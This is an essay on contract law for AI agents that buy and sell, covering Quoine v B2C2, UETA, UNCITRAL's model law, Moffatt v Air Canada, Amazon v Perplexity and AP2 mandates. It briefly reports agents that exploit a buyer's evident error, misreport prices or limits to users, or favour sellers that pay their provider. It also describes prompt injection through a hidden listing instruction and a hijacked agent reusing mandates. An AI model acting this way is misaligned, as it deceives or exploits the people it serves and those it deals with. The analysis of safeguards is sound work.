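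Quoine pointed to a March 2017 risk notice in which it said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice had not changed the contract, because Quoine had put it on its website without telling customers that their terms were changing. The trial judge thought the notice was otherwise clear enough to enforce, but the appeal court read it as covering only prices that the exchange's system had got wrong. An operator that wants the power to cancel trades at absurd prices should therefore say so plainly in its terms and tell its customers.

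This left Quoine with the argument that the sales themselves were invalid because of a mistake.

### A mistake that nobody was awake to notice

A contract usually binds people even if they made a mistake, because the other side can only go by what they said. The main exception is when the other side knew about the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, a seller accidentally listed a $3,854 printer at $66, and customers ordered 4,086 of them. The seller didn't have to honour the orders of the buyers who sued, because they knew the price was wrong when they ordered.

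Singapore law has two versions of this exception. If one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, there is no contract. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If one side should have known but didn't, a court can cancel the contract only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

Neither version fits a sale between programs well, because programs know nothing and the people involved learned of the trades only afterwards. If the law considered only what people knew at the moment of sale, a firm could avoid the exception by trading through software. The commentators Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik raised this problem after the trial.

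Quoine suggested asking what the two sides would have known if they had met on a trading floor that night. The trial judge called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade without any human involvement.

### The programmer's state of mind

The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal first considered how programs can make contracts. An English court had already held that insurers were bound by policies that software issued automatically, even though nobody at the insurers knew about the individual sales. The traders on Quoine's exchange had likewise accepted any trades their programs made within the programs' settings.

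B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer set it to do, so the court should look at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. He didn't have to foresee the exact fault, which was the majority's answer to Low and Mik's further objection that no programmer can know about a future mistake.

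The relevant period runs from the writing of the program to the moment of the trade. The law firm WongPartnership points out in *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* that the trial judge had considered only the time of writing. If Boonen had noticed on 17 April that Quoine's orders were disappearing, and had left his program running in the hope of a windfall, the majority's test would have taken this into account, unlike the trial judge's.

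Boonen thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was possible but unlikely, and he had not considered in any detail how one might happen. He had not thought about customers with loans, and he learned of the fault only after the trades. The trial judge found his pricing opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

The majority also upheld the trades on a separate ground, the kind of mistake Pulsar and Tomita had made. The orders placed for them were to buy at the best available price, and that is what happened. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and a mistaken assumption about the circumstances of a deal doesn't make it void, even if it explains why someone agreed to it.

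This is a risk for anyone who tells an agent to get "the best price available". The agent can follow that instruction exactly and still pay 250 times the market price, and the law may not treat the overpayment as a mistake that releases its principal from the contract. A price limit of even 1 bitcoin per ether on the exchange's orders would have prevented all of B2C2's trades.

The judge didn't order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial that he thought this would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

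The majority's best argument is that the traders could have bargained for a right to review each trade but chose not to. A court that reviewed prices afterwards would give them a protection they had never agreed on, and could disrupt later deals. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the British judge who dissented, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He thought the majority had ignored the state of the market when the trades took place, which is usually what reveals a mistake. In 2016, Boonen could reasonably have believed that some extraordinary event might one day push ether to 10 bitcoin, but no such event had happened on the night of the trades. Under the majority's test, however, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew in advance that nobody would ever pay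 that price except by mistake.

Lord Mance asked instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. In his view, the court should be able to cancel the trades if the only possible explanation was a fundamental error. Boonen had himself shown what a reasonable trader would think when he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

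The majority gave this email little weight because it came after the trades. Lord Mance thought it showed what B2C2 would have known if anyone there had been watching. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. People who use them accept some risks, but in his view these don't include being bound by a deal that anyone could see resulted from a breakdown.

He didn't think this test was unusual, because contract law already judges people by what a reasonable person would have understood from their words. He thought courts could give relief even though the parties could have written their own rule for such errors, since that is true of most mistakes and courts still give relief. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He would have made cancellation discretionary, so that a court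 could refuse it when an innocent buyer had since acquired the coins. Nobody had argued that B2C2's resales made cancellation impossible here.

Lord Mance's argument is convincing for a price 250 times too high, but smaller errors are harder to judge. Some of that night's other trades were at 0.05 bitcoin, about 25% above the market rate, and at least one was at 1 bitcoin, 25 times the market rate. A reasonable trader would see the 1 bitcoin price as an error but might take 0.05 bitcoin for a sudden price rise. Lord Mance's test would let doubtful trades stand, but the two sides might have to go to court to find out which trades were doubtful. An exchange could avoid this by announcing in advance that it will cancel any trade at, say, more than three times the market price.

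### When no programmer foresaw the offer

The majority applied its rule only to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The majority's approach works only when the programmer's state of mind can explain the offer, so determinism may not be what matters. A language model with its random choices switched off could in principle give the same answer to the same input every time, but no programmer would have chosen its offers.

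Suppose a supplier's agent sells paper cups at $90 for a case of 20 packs. A café's agent misreads the listing and offers $90 a pack, or $1,800 a case. The supplier's agent writes in its working notes that the buyer has probably confused packs with cases, and then accepts. The supplier is asleep, and the model's developer knows nothing about the cups or the sale.

If a human sales clerk had noticed the error and accepted, the sale would probably be void. A sale made by software would probably stand under the majority's test, because no person knew about the error or planned to exploit it, so the supplier would be better off for having delegated the sale.

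The majority counted the knowledge of the person running a program as well as that of its programmer, and it didn't require either to foresee the particular error. This test works better if the supplier has told the agent to accept offers from buyers who have obviously misread the price. Without such an instruction, a court would have to decide whether to consider the knowledge of the model's developer, the company that built the agent or the supplier, and possibly none of them had thought about errors. The test also gives a developer who has never considered the problem a better defence than one who has studied it carefully.

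Lord Mance's test is easier to apply here because a court could ask what a reasonable cup seller would have thought on reading the messages, without deciding what any program knew. But the test helps only when the price is plainly wrong. In one of Anthropic's markets, for example, a weaker agent accepted a low price for the folding bike that was not an obvious error. A principal whose agent bargains badly would lose under either test.

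Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, discusses the case alongside newer disputes in an article on AI agents that make deals. In one dispute, a man persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for $1. Existing law can handle this fairly easily, because the buyer was a person who must have known that the dealer didn't mean to sell at that price.

In another case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. The decision covers who is responsible for what a chatbot says, but not what happens when an agent takes advantage of the other side's error.

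Gilbert + Tobin describe two approaches to agents that are too independent to count as tools. Lauren Scholz, whose work Quoine had cited at trial, would treat programs as "constructive agents", so that courts could apply parts of agency law to their contracts without treating them as people. A court might then attribute to the supplier what the cup seller's agent wrote in its notes. But those notes would need to be reliable, and Pan and colleagues found that agents don't always report accurately, even to their own users.

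A second scholar, Oliver, argues that anyone who sets up an agent to make contracts openly offers to deal on whatever terms the agent reaches. This avoids expensive legal argument over what a program believed or intended. But on its own, it would leave the café paying $1,800 for a $90 case of cups, so some limit on which of an agent's acts bind its principal is still necessary. The majority accepted that legislatures might eventually want to redesign the rules.

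## Statutes and model laws on contracts made by machines

Long before Quoine's case, American lawmakers had answered its first question, whether two programs can make a contract. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, finished the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule and covers most of the gap.

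The Act calls a program that makes contracts an "electronic agent". The term is misleading, because the drafters' comments treat the program as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Section 14, reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets two such programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also make a contract with a program by doing something, such as pressing a "buy" button, that she is free to refuse to do and has reason to know will complete the deal.

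Under section 14, a principal can't avoid a contract merely because nobody on their side saw the deal. The principal's responsibility for what the program did comes from section 9, not section 14. Under section 9, an electronic message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' example is a business computer programmed to order more stock when supplies run low.

A language model that agrees to a high price while negotiating fits this example less well, because nobody programmed that order. The drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

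### When a person may undo an error

Section 10 lets an individual undo some transactions that result from a mistake. Suppose a woman selling an old bike types $6.50 instead of $65, and a buyer's agent accepts at once. She can undo the sale if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the buyer promptly once she notices, take reasonable steps to return the payment, and not have benefited from the payment.

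A confirmation screen reading "Sell for $6.50?" would have given her that chance, so anyone who uses a program to deal with the public has good reason to add one. A marketplace can't remove the right in its terms, because the Act forbids the parties to change it by agreement.

The right covers only mistakes a person makes while dealing with someone else's program. If the woman's own agent had entered $6.50, that would be a system error under the drafters' comments, left mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. The Act therefore protects people who bargain for themselves better than people who use agents. This made sense in 1999, when customers usually typed their own orders into a shop's program.

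Two principals who both use agents can still protect themselves by agreeing on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose a marketplace's rules require both agents to send the final price to their principals for confirmation. If only the buyer's side does this, the buyer can avoid the effect of an error that the seller would have caught by following the procedure.

### The United Nations model law

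The newest international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in July 2024. That December, the General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it when they revise their laws on electronic commerce. A model law is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

It applies to programs whose output can vary as well as to deterministic ones, so it covers language models. Like section 14, it prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract only because no person reviewed what the program did.

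If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something was, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure governs under Article 7. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. In its guide, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests that a court look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and a surprising outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

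Under UNCITRAL's model law, a company that hosts an agent on its own servers doesn't become the user just by running it. UNCITRAL had such services in mind because people now often rely on systems they can't program or control. The model law leaves any claim the user may have against the company to other law.

The drafters also considered a rule on what a person "knows" when her program acts. One suggestion was to look at how the program was designed and put into operation, much as the Singapore majority did in the Quoine case. They left the rule out because countries' existing rules differ so much, which leaves the question to judges.

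Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on a program's act if the person responsible for the program could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The article covers interference by outsiders as well as programming faults. It should also protect a buyer if a shop hides in its product listing an instruction that makes her agent raise its offer. The shop would know that she did not expect this, so it could not hold her to the higher price.

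Article 8 depends on what the other party should have known, which brings it closer to Lord Mance's dissent than to the majority's test. But it may not help the café whose agent offered $1,800 for a $90 case of cups. The supplier's program noted the error while the supplier slept, and article 7 attributes a program's actions to its user, but not the program's knowledge. The guide's standard is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, but it doesn't specify whether that person is asleep or reading the messages.

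The parties can agree to override article 8, unlike the American right to undo a typing error. A marketplace could remove the protection by writing "all purchases by agents are final" into its terms, unless some other law prevented it.

### The European proposals

The model law leaves consumer protection to other rules. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced rules for AI applications that help consumers make purchases. The institute's members adopted the rules in April 2025, but the institute is a private body, so its rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

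Two of the four professors who led that project have since worked on standard terms for businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is still a draft that the institute has not approved. Such terms could matter a good deal, because articles 7 and 8 of the model law both defer to what the parties have agreed.

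### A $900 phone on a $500 budget

In Stanford HAI's example, an agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. Suppose neither the buyer nor her agent told the shop about the budget.

Under the American Act, the two programs made a contract and the acceptance counts as the buyer's, so she owes $900. Section 10 doesn't release her, because her own program made the mistake. The law of mistake probably wouldn't either, since a price below retail gives the shop no reason to suspect a mistake.

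The result would be the same in a country that had enacted the model law, even with article 8. The buyer could argue that because she had set a $500 limit, she could not reasonably have expected a $900 purchase. A prominent warning from the developer that its agent sometimes exceeds budgets would weaken that argument. In any case, the second condition is not met, because the shop had no way of knowing that the purchase was unexpected.

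If her agent had written "my client can't go above $500" before accepting, that message would be the buyer's best evidence, even though disclosing a limit is usually bad bargaining. A shop that read it and then took $900 should have suspected that something was wrong, so article 8 could release her.

The shop can fairly reply that buyers say such things all the time. Pan and colleagues also found that agents sometimes present a flexible preference as a fixed limit. The more often agents bluff, the less a shop has to believe them when they tell the truth. A limit the shop can verify outside the conversation, such as one in a signed mandate, would be much harder to dismiss as a tactic.

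EU law already gives consumers a simpler remedy that doesn't depend on the institute's rules. They can withdraw from most online purchases from businesses within 14 days without giving a reason, so a consumer whose agent overspent on a phone could send it back. This right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for particular dates or a phone bought from a private individual.

If the buyer has to keep the phone, she may want the developer to cover her loss. Neither the American Act nor the model law gives her a claim against the developer, so she would have to rely on her contract with the developer or on consumer law. Her loss may also differ from the $400 that the agent overspent. If she can resell the phone for $800, she is $100 worse off, plus the trouble of selling it.

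If she is bound but refuses to pay, the shop can claim against her. If the phone cost the shop $700 and it has plenty in stock, it has lost a $200 profit. If article 8 releases her, the shop can't recover that profit from her, and it would probably struggle to recover it from a developer with which it has no contract.

### Tool, agent or separate entity

Lawyers disagree about whether this is the right way to treat software that bargains on its own. The table applies three positions to the $900 phone, assuming the shop didn't know about the limit.

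| Position | Buyer | Shop | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is a tool | Owes $900 | Keeps the sale | Answers to the buyer only under their contract or consumer law |
| Agency law applies by analogy | Owes $900 only if her own words or conduct made the agent seem authorised | May lose the sale, with no human agent to sue | Might have to answer in the agent's place |
| The program has its own standing or fund | Owes no more than the rules of the fund require | Claims against the fund | Might have to pay into the fund |

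The argument for treating the program as a tool is that the buyer can control the risk better than the shop can. The shop can't see her instructions, but she chose the program and could have picked one with a hard-coded spending cap. If she pays for its mistakes, she has a reason to choose carefully. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of what it produces.

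This position also prevents buyers from waiting to see how the price moves before deciding whether to keep a deal. If a secret limit of $500 could cancel the deal, the buyer might keep the phone when its market price rose to $1,100 and reveal the limit when it fell to $700. The shop would bear the risk of a fall but could not gain from a rise.

Gilbert + Tobin report Lauren Scholz's objection that vague instructions show too little intention to support a contractual promise. Someone who tells her agent to "find me a decent phone" has hardly agreed to every price it might accept. The objection is strong for open-ended instructions, although accepting it would give principals a reason to keep their instructions vague. If a buyer sets a $500 limit and her agent exceeds it, she has the opposite complaint, that she clearly said what she would not agree to.

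Supporters of the analogy with agency law would take that complaint seriously. If she had sent a friend to buy the phone with the same spending limit, she would owe $900 only if he had apparent authority to spend that much. She should arguably be no worse off for sending software. Applying the same rule to software would also encourage shops to ask for proof of authority before closing a large sale, which might take only one message.

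However, the analogy would release fewer people from their agents' contracts than it seems to. A buyer who gives her agent access to her shopping account and a stored card may have created the appearance of authority herself. A shop that receives an order from a familiar customer's account has little reason to ask about her budget.

A more serious problem arises when she is released. A human agent who oversteps his authority usually has to compensate the other side, because by acting he implicitly promised that he had it. A program can't pay, so the shop would bear the whole loss unless the law made the developer give that promise instead. This is one reason to share Desai and Riedl's doubts about applying existing agency law to software. Under UNCITRAL's guide, agency law still applies to the people involved, such as an employee who uses a purchasing program for her company.

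The proposal to give programs some legal standing has an old precedent. In Roman law, a slave could trade with a fund his master had set aside, and people who dealt with him could often claim from the master only up to the value of that fund. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. By 2020 it had moved away from the idea and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

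The best argument for a fund is that an agent can cause a loss even when no one was careless. The buyer set a clear limit, the developer tested the program and the shop sold a phone at an ordinary price. A fund could compensate whoever lost money without a lawsuit over fault, and both sides would know in advance how much it could pay. If the buyer were released from the contract and the fund held $150, the shop would recover $150 of its $200 lost profit.

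That $50 also raises the main objection, which is that a developer could put very little into the fund and leave everyone else with the rest of the loss. None of this requires the program to be a legal person. Car owners must carry insurance even though no one treats the car as the driver, and a marketplace could similarly require a deposit or an insurance policy for each agent.

### What the Air Canada case decided

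In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount but made no deal, although people sometimes cite the case as one in which a chatbot bound a company to a deal. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, and linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, and the airline refused the later claim.

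British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and had failed to do so, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The award compensated Moffatt for relying on false information, so the decision is not much help to the buyer or the shop in the $900 example. It is more relevant to what agents say while they bargain. A seller whose agent gives a made-up age for a bike might face a similar claim from a buyer who relied on that information, even if the seller had approved the price.

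The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Similarly, under Article 10 of the model law, a party that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. Few companies are likely to want to repeat Air Canada's argument, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

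An agent with a valid mandate still can't buy from a shop that refuses to deal with it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop, but Perplexity thought the customer's permission was enough.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily barred the Comet assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. She held that a customer's consent could not substitute for Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

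The Ninth Circuit overturned her order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally enter online platforms. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute that applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges therefore had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

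The answer depended on how Comet works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The browser runs on the customer's own machine. When the customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

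According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

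The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. So a customer's permission defeated the hacking claim on these facts, but it does not release her from the terms she accepted when she opened her account.

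In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He says people can't be expected to check the terms of every site they visit, but Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and site owners need some way to keep out hostile visitors.

The argument that helped Perplexity would also help the shop in the $900 example. If the assistant is just the customer's tool, the shop can more easily say that the customer accepted the price. Developers who want to avoid responsibility for their agents have good reason to call them tools, but their customers may lose money as a result.

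Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store. Customers who sent Muse there saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords.

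Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these are complaints about Meta, while the conditions bind only the customer. Amazon also uses a public file, robots.txt, to tell 99 named bots to stay off its whole site. It can't add Muse to the file because Meta hasn't published a name that identifies the agent to websites. Even if Muse were listed, it could ignore the file.

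On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling was based on the assumption that only the customer's machine was in contact with Amazon. If Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon themselves, the company would find it much harder to argue that only the customer was accessing the site.

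The trial judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

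## Signed mandates and other checks on an agent's authority and loyalty

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks her agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The paper points out that the user may never know about the cheaper offer. Unlike the agent that paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget, this one kept to its mandate, so its purchase would pass a check on its authority even though the user paid $25 too much.

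An agent's authority and the quality of its bargain need separate checks. Software can check authority by comparing the agreed price with the principal's limit. Someone judging the bargain has to find out what other offers were available and why the agent didn't take them.

### What the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It relies on signed digital documents, called mandates, that record what a user has authorised. The cryptographic signature lets recipients check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

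When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to supplying those goods. The user then sees the cart on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Because it shows the merchant's own cart, the agent can't misreport the price to her the way some agents did in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

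A user who will be absent when the agent buys can't review the cart first, so she signs "open" mandates that set conditions in advance. When the agent finds a cart that meets the conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key. The conditions can restrict the merchants, items, price, payment method and date. For repeat purchases, they can also set a total budget. The open mandates name the agent's key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

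These conditions have to be exact. In the documentation's example, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but version 0.2 has no condition for "close to the main stage", so someone would have to list the acceptable seats. Developers can define new conditions, but any company that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet a request can require the user to return and confirm.

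### A pair of shoes for $199

The documentation's sample purchase is a pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9. The open mandates let the agent buy one pair from one named merchant for at most $200, within an hour. The user leaves, and the merchant signs a cart containing the shoes at $199. The agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates took effect, and the closed checkout mandate six seconds later. The table shows what happens next.

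| Company | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Open and closed payment mandates | The signatures, that $199 is within the $200 limit, and that the money goes to the named merchant |
| Merchant | Open and closed checkout mandates, and a payment token from the credential provider | That the cart is the one it signed, and that the shoes and the merchant meet the user's conditions |
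| Merchant's payment processor | The token, with the payment mandates | That the token pays for this cart and no other |

The card network may also check the payment mandates. Both closed mandates contain a short code computed from the merchant's cart, so the codes no longer match if anyone swaps the cart. Finally, the merchant and the processor send signed receipts.

If the shoes had cost $210, the credential provider would have refused to release the token. The same check would have blocked payment for the $900 phone, whatever the agent had told the shop.

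The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't need to see it. In the documentation's example, however, the token carries the payment mandates through the merchant to the processor, so the system's builder has to make sure the merchant can't read them. By then the merchant has already signed a price of $199, so a leak would mainly affect the user's next purchase.

A hijacked agent might try to use the same open mandates for two carts and spend $398. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule is a weak defence when someone else controls the agent. The documentation says the payment companies may stop the second purchase, but doesn't require them to. It also suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key, which would help if the attacker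 had reached only the language model.

### Who vouches for the user's consent

In the sample purchase, the company that provides the agent, not the user, holds the key that signs the open mandates. The company signs on her behalf after recording her consent on its own screen. AP2 also allows her to sign with a credential issued by another company, such as her bank.

The choice matters if she says she approved a limit of $100 but the mandate has a limit of $200. The agent's provider would be the main witness to its own conduct, unless her credential was in her bank's app. In that case, the provider would have had to get the $200 limit approved on a screen it doesn't control.

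The agent also drafts the mandates that the user signs. It could list only merchants that pay its provider, and she might not notice that the cheaper ones were missing. Her signature would then make the list look like her own choice.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker. They claim only that the signed conditions limit how bad the outcome can be.

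AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss in a dispute, but either the user or the merchant can use the mandates and receipts as evidence. For example, a user can show that she never authorised $210, or a merchant can show that she authorised $199.

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* reports that Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026 and handed further work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In late August, the sample agents still dealt with simulated payment companies, and according to the documentation, users would delegate whole purchases "in the near future". Some rules for adopters are already strict. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that, under a companion standard for the whole shopping process, a merchant that has activated AP2 with a shopping platform can't accept an order from that platform without a checkout mandate.

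### Authority beyond payments

Many bargains, such as a refund claim or a swap of books, involve no card payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a broader kind of proof that would let anyone dealing with an agent verify that it is an AI agent, which person it acts for, and that this person has permitted the specific action. This could work like the permission that lets an app read someone's calendar, though more capable agents need closer limits.

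AP2 covers an agent's permission to act and leaves identifying the agent to other standards. Amazon complained that Meta's Muse agent doesn't identify itself. Identification would have answered that complaint, though Amazon could still have blocked the agent.

Principals need the same proof from the other side. The MACH Alliance, a group of business software companies, built a prototype in which a retailer's agent buys 100 tents from competing suppliers' agents. The group's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes how the retailer's agent refused to contact the supplier with the best advertised prices because that supplier couldn't prove that its agent was allowed to make commitments for it. The retailer gave up an apparent bargain, but a low price is worth little if the seller may later deny having agreed to it.

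*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026) proposes a signed authorisation that can be used for any kind of task and must state what the agent may do, under what constraints and for how long. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and may change or lapse.

Anthropic has considered a similar idea, according to press accounts of the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). A person close to the company said it had explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this to a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to the French civil code's *mandat*, which has existed since 1804 and gives a representative no power beyond its terms. The Insider notes that Anthropic declined to comment,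 and the idea may never become a product.

According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the signed documents would cover the user's objectives as well as her instructions. A record of her objectives would help a court or an auditor judge how well the agent had served her. But the other side could use it against her, since a buyer who read that the seller needs the money by Friday would offer less. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that the other side has to check, and a document that lists objectives would need that protection even more.

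Agents from different companies can rely on each other's documents only if they share a format. Clubic reports that France's competition authority has called for open standards in agent commerce, so that no dominant company can write the rules alone.

### Code that holds both limits

A signed mandate caps the price but lets agents haggle below it. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, has built a demonstration in which agents don't decide the price. In Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), agents still find each other and discuss what is on offer, but ordinary code, called the arbiter, receives both sides' limits and calculates the price.

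The buyer's side records the item and a private ceiling price in a mandate that nobody can alter afterwards. The seller's software submits a floor price, S, which its language model does not choose. The arbiter takes the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the seller's catalogue price, U, so the buyer never pays more than the catalogue price. If U is below S, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter sets the price by the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the midpoint, (U + S)/2.

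In Hodjat's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. U is the lower of the catalogue price and the buyer's ceiling, or $1,000, so the price is (1,000 + 910)/2, or $955. Each side gains $45. If the buyer's ceiling had been $900, there would have been no deal. If the catalogue price had been $960, U would have been $960 and the buyer would have paid $935.

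No agent can break a limit or negotiate a better price here, which removes much of the agent quality gap. But principals gain by misstating their limits, as Hodjat acknowledges. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $1,000 and know only that the seller's floor is equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $1,000. If she reports $1,000, she always gets a deal and pays $950 on average, so she gains $50. If she reports $933, she gets a deal only two times in three, but she then pays $900 on average and gains $100. Her average gain, including the times she gets no deal, is about $67. A third of the trades that would have helped both sides no longer happen. Software that is better at choosing what to report would also bring back some of the quality gap.

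Hodjat warns that the price can also reveal information about the limits, and in his example it reveals them completely. A buyer who knows the formula can double the $955 price, subtract her own $1,000 ceiling and get the seller's floor of $910. The seller can work out her ceiling in the same way.

The arbiter's offer binds the seller before it binds the buyer, who still has to approve it. She could decline the $955 offer, negotiate again with a ceiling of $912 and pay $911. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a later demonstration, with a hotel booking, that blocks repeated negotiations over identical conditions. A buyer might get round this by moving her stay by a day.

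Both principals have to trust whoever runs the arbiter. An operator that earned a commission on the price could set it at $975 instead of $955. The buyer would then infer that the seller's floor was $950, and the seller that the buyer's ceiling was $1,040. Neither figure would look suspicious, so they would discover the trick only by comparing their real limits. Publishing the code, as Cognizant has done, lets people check the formula but not the numbers the operator enters. An independent auditor with access to both limits could repeat the calculation, because the same limits always produce the same price.

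Hodjat expects that outside companies acceptable to both sides would have to run such arbiters, and he warns that they could become bottlenecks. His version also considers only price, so it would treat a refundable trip and a non-refundable one as the same bargain if the limits were the same. Any change to what the buyer wants requires a new deal.

### Finding out whether the bargain was good

The most direct way to check whether an agent understands its principal is to compare its rankings with hers, as Anthropic did in Project Swap. The comparison can include terms as well as goods. A buyer might rank a bike for $65 today above the same bike for $55 next week, while her agent ranks them the other way round. Comparing the rankings would expose the agent's wrong assumption about how much the delay matters to her before it did her any harm, but it would not show whether the seller would have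 accepted $50.

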